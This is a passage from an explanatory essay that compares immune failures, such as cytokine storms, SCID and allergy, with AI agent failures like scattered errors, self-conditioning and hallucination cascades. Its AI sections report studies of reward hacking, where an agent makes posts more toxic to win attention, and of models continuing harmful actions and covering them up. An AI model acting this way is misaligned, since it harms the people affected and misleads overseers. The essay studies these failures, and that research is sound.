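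There are also no measurements between four and 26 hours, although the model puts the peak at nine hours. Yiu and colleagues filled the gaps between samples with straight lines and fitted the model to points six hours apart. The points at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours therefore all lie on a line between the four-hour and 26-hour measurements, and the one-hour sample has little effect on the fit. The equation for interferon-gamma gives about 1,900 pg/mL at one hour, when the measured median was 44 pg/mL. Because the model misses the start of the storm by this much, it is weak evidence about whether the early growth was unstable.

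Yiu and colleagues then joined the nine equations so that each cytokine could speed up or slow down the others. This is a better test for instability, because cytokines that would each die away alone can grow together if they stimulate one another strongly enough. But every mode of the combined model decays, at rates from 0.84 to 5.82 per day.

The slowest of these modes takes about 20 hours to fall by half, compared with about 11 hours for interleukin-6, the slowest cytokine in the separate equations. The interactions therefore brought the system closer to instability without making it unstable. But the computer search began from the stable single-cytokine equations and included a small penalty for strong interactions. Another penalty kept the total damping almost unchanged. These penalties didn't guarantee the result, because one mode could still have grown if others had decayed faster.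 But they make the result less independent of the first model than it looks, and the combined model has the same gaps in its data.

### Could inflammation have a second resting state?

If a model like this one is right, response should be proportional to dose, so half as much drug would produce peaks half as high. In a bistable system, a dose just below the threshold does little lasting harm, but a slightly larger one starts inflammation that persists.

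*Modelling of the Innate and Adaptive Immune Response to SARS Viral Infection* (Leon, Tokarev and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which cytokines increase the number of macrophages and macrophages release more cytokines. In one version, with no virus present, the cytokine level has two stable values, 0 and 13.35 in the model's units, separated by a threshold at 6.53. Inflammation fades if the cytokine level starts below the threshold. If it starts above, the level rises to 13.35 and stays there.

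With different parameter values, the same equations make the healthy state unstable, so any trace of cytokine grows into lasting inflammation, while still other values make inflammation always fade. Determining whether the loop is stable therefore requires measuring how strongly the cells activate one another, as well as knowing which cells activate which.

Leon and colleagues also examined a loop in which cytokines kill cells and the dying cells release more cytokines. *Hyperinflammation and immunomodulation in influenza, SARS-CoV-2 and syncytial respiratory virus infection* describes this loop as an amplifier of cytokine storms. If its gain were above 1 in a healthy person, the smallest trace of cytokine would set it off. Healthy people always have traces of cytokine, so the gain must normally be below 1. Leon and colleagues conclude that cell death can worsen a storm, or tip ordinary inflammation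 into one, but can't sustain a storm alone. This is a good argument if, as they assume, inflammation doesn't itself change the gain.

The model also leaves out regulatory T cells, and some of its numbers are first estimates. It shows how a storm could have a second resting state, but not that any patient's storm did.

Psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly, inflamed patches of skin, is a more natural candidate for bistability. *A Systems Model for Immune Cell Interactions Unravels the Mechanism of Inflammation* (Valeyev, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2010) models two groups of immune cells that interact through two cytokines. In the healthy version, a small pulse of one cytokine produced a response nearly 100 times as large before both cytokines returned to normal. Slight changes in the cells' cytokine production created a second, inflamed resting state. A pulse of one cytokine could switch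 the system into that state, and a pulse of the other could switch it back. Other settings made the cytokine levels rise and fall indefinitely.

Bistability would explain why one patch of skin stays inflamed while the skin beside it, with the same genes, stays healthy. It fits the 2006 storm less well, because a second stable state should persist until something ends it, and cytokine levels in four of the six men returned to normal within two days. Treatment may have ended that state, though, so the men's recovery doesn't rule out bistability.

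### When the brake is weak

A mouse experiment shows that regulatory T cells can prevent a cytokine storm. In *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice* (2009), Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues used an antibody that acts on mouse CD28 much as TGN1412 acts on human CD28. It caused no storm in normal mice. The researchers also gave it to a second group after removing nearly all their regulatory T cells, which fell from about 13 per cent of CD4 T cells to 0.6 per cent. In these mice, interleukin-6 reached about 2,300 pg/mL, compared with 168 in normal mice, and TNF-alpha reached 500, compared with 56.

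The researchers' explanation is a negative feedback loop. When the antibody activates ordinary T cells, they release interleukin-2. Regulatory T cells consume it, multiply and suppress the cells that made it. Without regulatory T cells, nothing restrains the ordinary T cells in time.

In the simple loop, raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.95 increases the settled response tenfold, which is roughly the difference between the two groups of mice. A weaker brake can therefore produce a surge this large without pushing the gain above 1. The cytokines had also disappeared from the mice's blood by 24 hours without steroids. That is better evidence of a stable loop than the men's recovery, because treatment can't explain it. But the mice did not reproduce the human storm exactly. For instance, their interferon-gamma stayed low.

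It isn't clear why regulatory T cells failed to protect the men. Monkeys had also tolerated TGN1412. Laboratory tests on human blood missed the danger too. According to *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist*, this is because T cells respond to the antibody only if contact with other cells in the tissues has already primed them, and T cells circulating in the blood lack this priming. Later volunteers received very low doses of the antibody, renamed TAB08. *In or out of control* reports that it made them release interleukin-10, a cytokine that calms inflammation. This release is a sign of active regulatory T cells, so human regulatory T cells apparently do respond to the drug, at least at low doses.

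A cytokine storm may also weaken the mechanisms that restrain inflammation. *The "cytokine storm" in infection and sepsis* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. High levels of TNF-alpha can make cells resistant to interleukin-10, regulatory T cells can become exhausted, and many of the lymphocytes that might end the response die. If restraint weakens as inflammation grows, the loop's gain rises with the level of inflammation, as in the imaginary loop with a threshold at 10. Fan and colleagues conclude that the inflammation becomes a self-perpetuating cycle "decoupled from the original stimulus".

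That would be real instability, but some evidence in the same review suggests otherwise. In sepsis, antibiotics reduce both the bacteria and the organ damage that cytokines cause. In viral pneumonia, antiviral drugs reduce lung injury by lowering the amount of virus and the cytokine release that follows. If inflammation were fully independent of its trigger, removing the microbes should have little effect on it. Fan and colleagues also say that the trigger is often too strong or lasts too long. Decoupling is more plausible in patients who stay inflamed after the infection clears, although even then injured tissue can release danger signals that act as a new trigger.

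### Three ways to reach the same level

Fajgenbaum and June propose identifying a cytokine storm by high cytokine levels in the blood, acute symptoms of inflammation throughout the body, and organ damage beyond what a normal response would cause. These criteria describe an outcome, not the gain of the feedback loop that produced it. Very different loops can lead to the same cytokine level.

| Cause | Input per pass | Gain | Passes to reach 19 | Level 10 passes after the input stops at 20 |
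|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized trigger | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Weak brake | 1 | 0.95 | 59 | 12 |
| True instability | 1 | 1.05 | 14 | 33 |

A blood test that finds a level of about 20 can't distinguish these causes, but the level changes differently for each one after the trigger stops. It falls quickly, falls slowly or keeps rising, depending on the cause. In the bistable version of true instability, the level would settle at a high value instead of rising forever.

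*The many faces of cytokine storm syndrome* (Ruscitti, 2026) similarly treats a storm as a final common pathway that many diseases can reach through a mistaken trigger, an excessive response or failed regulation. These mechanisms can also combine. In perforin deficiency, for example, killer cells lack the ability to destroy the infected cells that stimulate them, so the trigger persists.

The 2006 storm looks most like the result of an oversized trigger and a brake that responded too weakly or too late. One dose stimulated T cells throughout the body, regardless of which antigen they recognized. The mice without regulatory T cells clearly had a weak brake. True instability is the hardest cause to establish in a patient, because the best evidence would be inflammation that kept growing after the trigger had gone, and doctors can't withhold treatment to watch for it.

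Emily Whitehead's recovery is compatible with either a stable or an unstable loop. Her engineered T cells multiplied as they found leukaemia cells, so the response could have grown because its trigger was growing. Blocking interleukin-6 helped her within hours, which suggests that it interrupted an important part of the loop. But lowering the gain from 0.95 to 0.5 would eventually cut the response to a tenth of its size, so her improvement doesn't prove that the gain was ever above 1.

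Pairing cytokine storms with control instability is therefore too broad. The pairing holds only for storms in which the feedback loop's gain exceeds 1, at rest or beyond a threshold, and an agent's errors would have to meet the same condition. The difference also affects treatment. If the loop is stable, removing the trigger will eventually end the storm, provided the patient survives long enough. If the gain is still above 1, doctors have to weaken the loop as well as remove the trigger.

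## Are an agent's scattered errors a sign of instability?

An AI agent that attempts the same job thirty times may fail in several different ways. This inconsistency doesn't prove that the agent is unstable, though people often call it that. A loop is unstable only if a small disturbance grows as it goes round, and inconsistent results don't establish that anything has grown. Separating inconsistency from error in general helps clarify what those results do prove.

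### Consistent misses and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the spread of its results around that average. The researchers then define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

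error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that always misses in the same way scores 0. A model whose results are right on average, but scattered, scores 1.

Suppose two robots have to place a plate in a slot of the dishwasher rack. The first always puts it too far right, by 7 cm on half its attempts and 9 cm on the others. The second puts it 9 cm too far right on half its attempts and 7 cm too far left on the others. If we measure error as the average squared miss, both robots have an error of (49 + 81) / 2, or 65.

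| | Average position | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 8 cm to the right | 64 | 1 | 65 | 0.015 |
| Second robot | 1 cm to the right | 1 | 64 | 65 | 0.985 |

The two robots need different repairs. Moving the first robot's aim 8 cm to the left cuts its error from 65 to 1. Correcting the second robot's aim barely helps, because its average is already nearly right. If its scatter comes from poor estimates of where the slot is, moving to the average of four separate estimates divides the variance by four and reduces the error to 17. The first robot would gain almost nothing from this averaging.

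### Longer runs, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, safety questions (such as whether the model would accept being shut down), and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the exams, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

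Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

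The second comparison accounts for differences between questions, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning scatters the errors, because a model might reason longer on the attempts where it is unsure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined, and one of the hot mess paper's own results supports this doubt. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused the incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it.

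The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less scattered on easy general-knowledge questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend is noisy. In the paper's survey, some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. With 11 respondents, the survey is better evidence of how people use the two words than of how AI systems fail.

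The last experiment used much smaller models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The researchers trained them to imitate an optimizer, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by taking small steps downhill. Each model then took 2,048 steps, predicting each one from the position it had reached with the previous step. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with model size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

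The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in the science exam and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. An agent usually can't average actions such as deleting a customer's files, because it can't return the world to its earlier state between attempts.

### What can a consistent miss mean?

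The paper associates bias with pursuing a wrong goal, and variance with industrial accidents. In their summary for a wider audience, Hägele and colleagues illustrate such an accident with an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that consistent errors may come from inability. In the optimizer experiment, the small models had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path to the bottom, not because anyone had trained them to go elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a particular way.

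Diagnosis depends on telling capability failure from goal misdirection, and error-incoherence can't separate them. Suppose one robot leaves glass plates on the table every evening because it can't see them, and another loads clean plates every evening. Both have an error-incoherence of 0, although the first has a capability failure and the second has goal misdirection. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. Reward hacking arises from the second gap. But the first still combines inability with goal misgeneralization, the two failures that are hardest to separate by watching an agent.

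RobertM also objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost exactly 1, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM doesn't find this score reassuring about what the model might pursue. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the measure describes the makeup of errors, regardless of how many there are, and that this model would be in a better position than most because any unintended goal would vary between runs. Sohl-Dickstein also accepts that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

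The reply about small errors is less convincing when the errors are rare but purposeful. A robot might wash only dirty plates at 99 dinners out of 100, and at the other dinner skilfully load every clean plate in the house. If a correct dinner scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, the average is 0.01, bias² is 0.0001, variance is 0.0099, and error-incoherence is 0.99. The measure groups this failure with random accidents, although the robot competently pursued the wrong result at that dinner. Watching what it did there would be more informative than the score.

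*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a related oddity, in which two models that are equally consistent in the ordinary sense get very different scores. If a model gives the right answer eight times out of nine, the main version of the measure attributes all its error to variance and scores it 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once, it scores 0.125. The paper also reanalysed Hägele's raw data and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size.

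Variation may also be harmless. Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference. They wrote 175 short questions meant to rule out both explanations, asked each one 20 times, and had another language model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Leading models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, which suggests that some of the scatter in other studies comes from the questions. Several models that researchers had retrained on narrow data, such as insecure computer code, were much less consistent. Asked 20 times who it was, one of these gave five incompatible identities, while the original model gave one.

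Another limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that bias can't be calculated without a known right answer. A right answer is harder to specify for "tidy the kitchen" than for an exam question. For the open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied.

After the criticism, one of the authors agreed in a comment that "coherence" had caused confusion, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and its authors now stress that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. The narrower term is better because a model can have scattered errors and still be highly consistent when it succeeds. The finding about longer runs still holds on this narrower reading, at least as a correlation.

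### Why variance is not instability

The 20 answers about identity came from 20 separate conversations, so no answer could influence another, and their scatter can't have come from a feedback loop between them. More generally, an agent can be stable or unstable whether or not its errors are scattered.

The simple loop that represented cytokine levels can also represent an agent that has to keep a level at zero, such as the tilt of the robot's tray. In the table, each loop runs many times for 50 passes, and the error is the average squared distance from zero at the end of a run. The random pushes have a mean of zero and a variance of 1.

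| Gain | What disturbs the loop | Error after 50 passes | Error-incoherence | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The same push of 1 on every pass | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | A random push on every pass | 1.3 | 1 | Yes |
| 1.05 | The same push of 1, once at the start | 132 | 0 | No |
| 1.05 | A random push on every pass | 1,273 | 1 | No |

The second loop is noisy but stable, because each push fades within a few passes. The third is unstable but fails in exactly the same way every time. If the robot with the stoneware always starts with a slight tilt to the left, the plates will always fall on the same side of the table. If the first tilt varies between left and right, the same defect will scatter the plates over both sides. Error-incoherence then depends mostly on the tray's initial tilt and hardly at all on the loop.

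Error-incoherence can increase over a long run even when the gain is below 1. Suppose an agent's aim is always 3 units off target, so that bias² is 9. The agent starts at its aim, each pass adds a random disturbance with a variance of 1, and its corrections give the loop a gain of 0.95. After one pass the variance is 1 and error-incoherence is 0.10. After 50 passes the variance is 10.2 and error-incoherence is 0.53. The errors have become much more scattered, even though every disturbance shrinks with each later pass. Hägele and colleagues similarly attribute their own result to variance that accumulates when nothing corrects it, but say that they didn't investigate the mechanism.

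The optimizer experiment comes closest to testing stability, because each step the model takes determines what it sees next. The model always chose its most likely output, so the scatter came from the 4,096 different starting points, not from chance during the run. But those starting points were already spread out. To show instability, the experiment would need to start two runs at almost the same place and find that they move apart.

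### Measuring whether a small change grows

The standard measure of how quickly nearby runs separate is the Lyapunov exponent. If two runs start a distance d₀ apart and are d apart after K steps, the exponent over those steps is

Λ = (1 / K) × ln(d / d₀)

The gap grows if the exponent is positive and closes if it is negative. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives repeated multiplication by a number above 1 as the simplest example of sensitivity to small changes. A loop with a gain above 1 multiplies a disturbance in this way on each pass. With a gain of 1.05, the exponent is ln 1.05, or about 0.049, and a disturbance of 0.001 takes about 142 passes to reach 1.

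*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists measuring this exponent for text generation as an open problem. One difficulty is that a model's text changes in jumps. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), researchers slightly disturbed a model's internal activity while it was reasoning. At first the model chose the same words as in the undisturbed run, and the difference in internal activity could even shrink. Once a word changed, the two runs quickly diverged. This is evidence of sensitivity to small changes, but the jumps kept the researchers from getting a reliable overall exponent.

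*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the usual Lyapunov exponent may not detect a finite change that grows quickly for a while, because it averages the effect of infinitely small changes over infinite time. This could happen in a bistable loop, where a disturbance grows only if it exceeds the threshold.

Investigators also have to decide what counts as distance between runs. For diagnosis, it should reflect how well the task is going. Two runs that solve an equation by different methods have very different wording but the same answer. Similarly, a tiny change in the light may lead a robot to start with a different plate, which changes all its later movements, but all the dirty plates are still in the dishwasher by dinner.

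To test for instability, an investigator could copy an agent's run at an early stage, make a small change in one copy, and let both continue. Because two copies can diverge by chance, the investigator would compare them with pairs in which nothing was changed. If the changed pair diverged more than the unchanged pairs, and the difference kept growing, that would be evidence of instability. If the agent noticed the change and got back on course, that would be evidence of stability, at least for a disturbance of that size. The investigator should then hide the agent's own earlier output from it. If this stopped the divergence from growing, the feedback loop would probably run through that output.

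### When a model reads its own mistakes

A language-model agent usually keeps a record of its actions and reads that record before it acts again. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in the record cause more mistakes. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that answered without thinking first had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

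Long runs fail more often even without feedback. If a model gets each turn right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a perfect run falls below half after 69 turns. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns also declined over the run. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just old errors carried forward.

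To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers. Even when every answer in it was correct, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Putting wrong answers into the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and more wrong answers lowered it more, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models they tested almost entirely overcame the effect of length but still suffered from self-conditioning. They report the same problem in three agent benchmarks that are more realistic.

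This is direct evidence of a feedback loop, but a feedback loop may still be stable. Suppose that a model makes mistakes on 2 per cent of turns when its record is clean, and that errors in the record raise this rate as follows:

error rate = 2% + s × share of the record that is wrong

If s is 0.5, the error rate rises to 4 per cent and stays there. If s is 0.9, it settles at 20 per cent, so a stable loop can still do a lot of damage, as with cytokines. The loop is unstable only if s is above 1, when each increase in the share of errors produces a larger increase in the error rate, until nearly every answer is wrong. The experiment shows that s is above zero, but to establish instability it would have to show that ten extra percentage points of error in the record lower the model's accuracy by more than ten points.

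Thinking before answering can break the loop. Qwen3 models that did so showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their thinking didn't refer to those answers. For models that don't think first, removing the earlier record reduced the effect, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Since most leading agents now think before they act, this loop may matter less than it did in 2025. Making the task simpler can also prevent the breakdown. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models from the same family could keep a written counter going where the running total failed, because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it.

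Models can get stuck on a single mistake as well as make more mistakes. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, describe a familiar case in which a model keeps proposing the same failed fix for a computer program, then finds a good one as soon as the user opens a new chat. They tested ten models by placing wrong answers in the conversation as if the model had already given them. This reduced the performance of three leading models by 38 per cent on mathematics and 40 per cent on coding. In further tests on smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14 per cent as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

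This kind of loop makes errors more consistent. The models tended to repeat the wrong answer already in the conversation, and they explored fewer alternatives on open-ended tasks. An investigator who measured error-incoherence in such a conversation could find a low value and suspect a wrong goal, even though a new conversation would show that the model was able and willing to answer correctly. Some repeated attempts should therefore start in a new conversation.

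Nam and colleagues wrote the repeated mistakes into the conversation, so they measured how strongly one pass of the loop affects the next answer, not how the loop develops on its own. They also found that reinforcement learning on conversations containing artificial mistakes improved performance in bad conversations by 43 to 60 per cent, compared with the same training without the mistakes. The training taught models to recover from a disturbance, which in control terms means lowering the gain.

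As an example of failed recovery, they cite a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which a user gave a task's instructions one piece at a time. Models often answered too early, and their wrong answers made the final answer worse even after they had all the instructions. But an error that only persists has a gain of 1, and the loop would be unstable only if the errors got worse over time.

### When the record contains harm

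The feedback can also run through the outside world. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes an agent that writes social media posts to attract attention. It looks at how its earlier posts performed and makes the next one more controversial, which increases both attention and toxicity. The agent is competent at what it was told to do, so this is reward hacking, a form of goal misdirection, but the loop makes it progressively worse. An engineer could reduce the harm by changing the objective or interrupting the loop.

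*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether an agent will continue a harmful course already under way. It presented 17 models with 100 invented situations in areas such as health care, finance and research. In each, the record showed three harmful actions, and the model had to choose the next action from two safe options and two harmful ones.

With neutral instructions, four of the most capable models never chose a harmful option. When also told to be consistent with their past behaviour, they chose one in 91 to 98 per cent of the situations. But if the three earlier actions were safe, no model chose harm in more than 8 per cent of situations, even when told to be consistent. One model nearly always changed from safe to harmful choices after a single harmful action in the record, while another hardly changed until there were two.

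These thresholds resemble those of the bistable loops in models of inflammation. The resemblance is suggestive, but the experiment covers only one decision. The model never saw the results of its choice or had a chance to revise it, and the experimenter, not the model, produced the record. Testing whether harm would grow would require the model to act repeatedly, with each of its own choices added to the record. Rodríguez Salgado also turned off the models' reasoning where possible. This could make a large difference, because reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task.

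Under neutral instructions, the four models returned to safe behaviour immediately after three harmful actions, which are a considerable disturbance. The effective gain of this loop was close to zero in these models until someone told them to be consistent. Stability therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a test with one set of instructions may be a poor guide to stability under another.

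Some other models did choose harmful options under neutral instructions, in up to 76 per cent of the situations. The study didn't test neutral instructions with a record of safe actions, so its results can't show whether the record led to these choices or those models were more willing to choose harm whatever came before.

The harmful choices may also have been competent pursuit of a bad goal rather than errors. An agent told to be consistent, and shown a record of misconduct, might reasonably conclude that its instructions require misconduct. The record would then matter because it defines the goal. In some cases the models went further than the record and chose to cover up what had happened. If repeated choices became steadily worse, the agent would have both goal misdirection and control instability, and repairing one would not necessarily repair the other.

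### Errors that spread from one agent to another

Many systems now divide a job between several agents that read one another's work. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes how errors spread through systems that search for documents and then reason about them. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model invents and presents as fact.) For example, the first document may be false, or a model may draw a wrong conclusion from a true one, and later stages build on the mistake. In another type of cascade, each stage treats the previous result as more certain than it was. One agent might report that the plates are probably clean, the next might record that they are clean, and a third might put them in the cupboard without looking.

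Passing a mistake along doesn't make a system unstable. In a one-way chain of agents, an error can do great harm at the end, but it never returns to the start. An error can grow without limit only if the system has a loop, such as a shared memory that all the agents read and write.

Suppose four agents share a memory, and each agent that reads another's false claim has a 20 per cent chance of adding a new false claim based on it. Three agents read each claim, so it leads to 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, new ones on average. Because this gain is below 1, one invented fact produces about 2.5 false claims in total, including itself, before the process dies out. With seven such agents, six read each claim and the gain is 1.2, so false claims can multiply indefinitely. Testing the agents separately would not explain the change, because no single agent has become worse.

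These numbers are invented, and good measurements of this kind are scarce. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes networks of medical agents that learn from one another's cases, argues that a plausible but invented chain of reasoning could corrupt the whole network's knowledge. It gives no measured rate of spread. Its most useful point is that agents built in similar ways may invent the same things. Voting among agents relies on their mistakes being largely independent. If they share a mistake, voting has the same weakness as averaging, which removes scatter but not bias.

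### Is a hallucination cascade an autoimmune disease?

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares the failures of agent systems with several diseases. For example, it compares infinite loops to cancer, running out of resources to a loss of blood supply, and hallucination cascades to autoimmunity. In Banu's account of these cascades, one agent invents a fact, another takes it for the truth, and the error grows as it passes between them. The underlying fault is that the system can't tell its own output from an observation of the outside world.

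The comparison describes that fault better than it first appears to, because autoimmune disease and hallucination cascades both involve a mistake about origin. In autoimmune disease, the immune system mistakes part of the body for something foreign and attacks it. Agents in a hallucination cascade mistake their own invention for outside information, but they trust it.

A cascade is defined by its growth. If a second agent checks the first agent's invented fact and rejects it, there is an error but no cascade. Autoimmune disease doesn't need a runaway loop. In people without a working *AIRE* gene, the main fault is that T cells have the wrong target. A cascade's mechanism is closer to the feedback loop in a cytokine storm, and like a storm, it counts as unstable only if the gain is above 1.

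The agents in a cascade needn't have a wrong goal either. They may all be trying to establish the truth, and one may make the first false statement because it can't recognise what it doesn't know. The cascade would then begin as a capability failure and spread through a loop. An engineer who took the word "autoimmunity" as a diagnosis might look for a misdirected goal and find none.

Banu compares how biological and software components connect and what signals they exchange, without claiming that their mechanisms are the same. The comparison suggests a sensible remedy, which is to label each piece of information with its source and limit how far agents trust it. An agent that knows a claim came from a colleague's guess can look for independent evidence before repeating it. In the example with seven agents, if labels halved the chance that a reader would build on a false claim, the gain would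 fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The agents would still invent facts as often as before, but each invention would soon stop spreading.

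## What tests tell immune failures apart, and would they work on agents?

Bruton separated the proteins in his patient's serum and found that one fraction was missing, so he didn't have to wait for the boy's next infection to identify the problem. Immunologists still run tests like this. They examine one part of the immune system outside the body, expose the system to a chosen target, or give a treatment and watch what changes. Engineers could diagnose agents with similar tests, provided agents respond to testing as cells do.

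### Testing one part

A baby with SCID usually looks healthy at birth but is much more likely to survive if treated early. Puck and Gennery (2021), in *Establishing Newborn Screening for SCID in the USA; Experience in California*, cite an American series in which 96 per cent of infants who had a transplant before three and a half months of age survived. In a larger study, only about half of those who were older and had an active infection survived. Doctors therefore need a test that works before symptoms appear.

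The standard test uses a by-product of T-cell development. While building its receptor, a young T cell cuts out a piece of DNA, which closes into a ring called a T-cell receptor excision circle, or TREC. Laboratories count these rings in a spot of dried blood. A very low count means the thymus has released few new T cells.

California screened 3.25 million newborns in six and a half years and called back 562 of them, about one in 6,000, for a full blood test. Of these, 213 had too few T cells, and 50 had SCID or one of its partial forms. Two other children passed the screen and fell ill later. The screen caught 50 of the 52 known cases, but about nine in ten of the babies called back did not have SCID.

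Many of the babies with those other results had different disorders that needed care. Some had low counts because their mothers had taken immunosuppressive drugs in pregnancy, and their T cells recovered once the drugs wore off. Duintjer, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Second-tier genetics improves newborn screening accuracy for SCID*, studied 68 Dutch newborns with low counts. Five had SCID, so the result was right 7.4 per cent of the time if SCID was the only target, and 22.1 per cent if other inherited immune defects counted too.

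Duintjer and colleagues calculate that adding gene sequencing as a second test would raise the 22.1 per cent to 55.2 per cent. Their scheme still refers every baby with an extremely low count straight away, whatever the sequencing finds. That precaution is sensible because sequencing missed a mutation in one of eight extra samples from children already known to have SCID.

Counting T cells doesn't show whether they work. Puck and Gennery note that babies with some immune defects have normal TREC counts but T cells that don't function. To find such a defect, a laboratory has to stimulate the cells and check whether they respond.

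The oxidative-burst test does this with neutrophils, white blood cells that swallow microbes and kill them with reactive oxygen. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited defect disables the enzyme that makes the oxygen compounds. A laboratory stimulates the neutrophils with a chemical and adds a dye that glows when oxidized. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The value of DHR-enzyme-linked immunosorbent assay*, tried a cheap version on 72 children in Beijing who had suspicious symptoms. The result was abnormal in all 38 children with the disease and in 3 of the 30 without it. (The other four had normal results and gene variants of uncertain importance.)

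A weak glow can also have other causes. The dye reaction needs a second enzyme, myeloperoxidase, and *Human inborn errors of the phagocyte respiratory burst* warns that people who lack it can appear to have chronic granulomatous disease. A test that measures the oxygen compounds directly distinguishes the two conditions. Leiding, Pettiford and colleagues (2026) write in *How I Treat* that paracetamol and sepsis can temporarily suppress the burst, and that the usual stimulant generally misses one mild form of the disease. *Clinical presentation, diagnosis, and treatment of chronic granulomatous disease* recommends repeating the test at least once and using two different stimulants.

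A vaccine tests a longer series of steps. The doctor injects it and later measures the patient's antibodies against it. A good response means that recognition, help from T cells and antibody production all worked, while a poor one shows only that at least one step failed. Elamine and colleagues consider this test particularly relevant to common variable immunodeficiency. The results are harder to interpret in patients who already receive donated antibodies, because many donors have had the same vaccines.

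### Recognizing a target and attacking it

A doctor can investigate hay fever by testing for IgE against grass pollen. Food allergy works in much the same way, but the figures are better because doctors can check the test result by feeding the patient the suspected food under supervision. *Differentiating Peanut Allergy from Sensitization in Polish Children* (Tworowska and Krogulska, 2026) describes such food challenges, with up to nine increasing doses of peanut given 15 minutes apart. The challenges are risky. Of the 22 children who reacted, 18 had anaphylaxis, a severe reaction that can affect the whole body.

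People who have IgE against a food are sensitized to it, but many can eat it safely. Tworowska and Krogulska cite surveys in which about 1 per cent of European children were allergic to peanut and 6 to 9 per cent were sensitized. *From Allergen Molecules to Molecular Immunotherapy of Nut Allergy* describes a British study of 933 eight-year-olds, 110 of whom were sensitized. Researchers were able to classify 91 of those 110 as allergic or not, and only 19 were allergic. In the other 72, the immune system recognized peanut but did no noticeable harm.

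The accuracy of the IgE test depends on how much IgE counts as a positive result. Sensitivity is the share of cases a test catches, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. *The diagnosis of food allergy* (2014) put the peanut test's sensitivity at 96 per cent and its specificity at 59 per cent. Riggioni, Ricci and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses on the accuracy of diagnostic tests*, used the threshold that worked best in each study and found a sensitivity of 81 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. A stricter threshold would produce this kind of difference, because it misses more cases but gives fewer false alarms.

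A laboratory can test for the attack more directly by mixing peanut with the patient's basophils, blood cells that carry IgE and release histamine. Riggioni and colleagues found that this test had a specificity of 90 per cent. In the Polish clinic, about 40 per cent of basophils responded in allergic children, compared with 9 per cent in sensitized children who could eat peanut.

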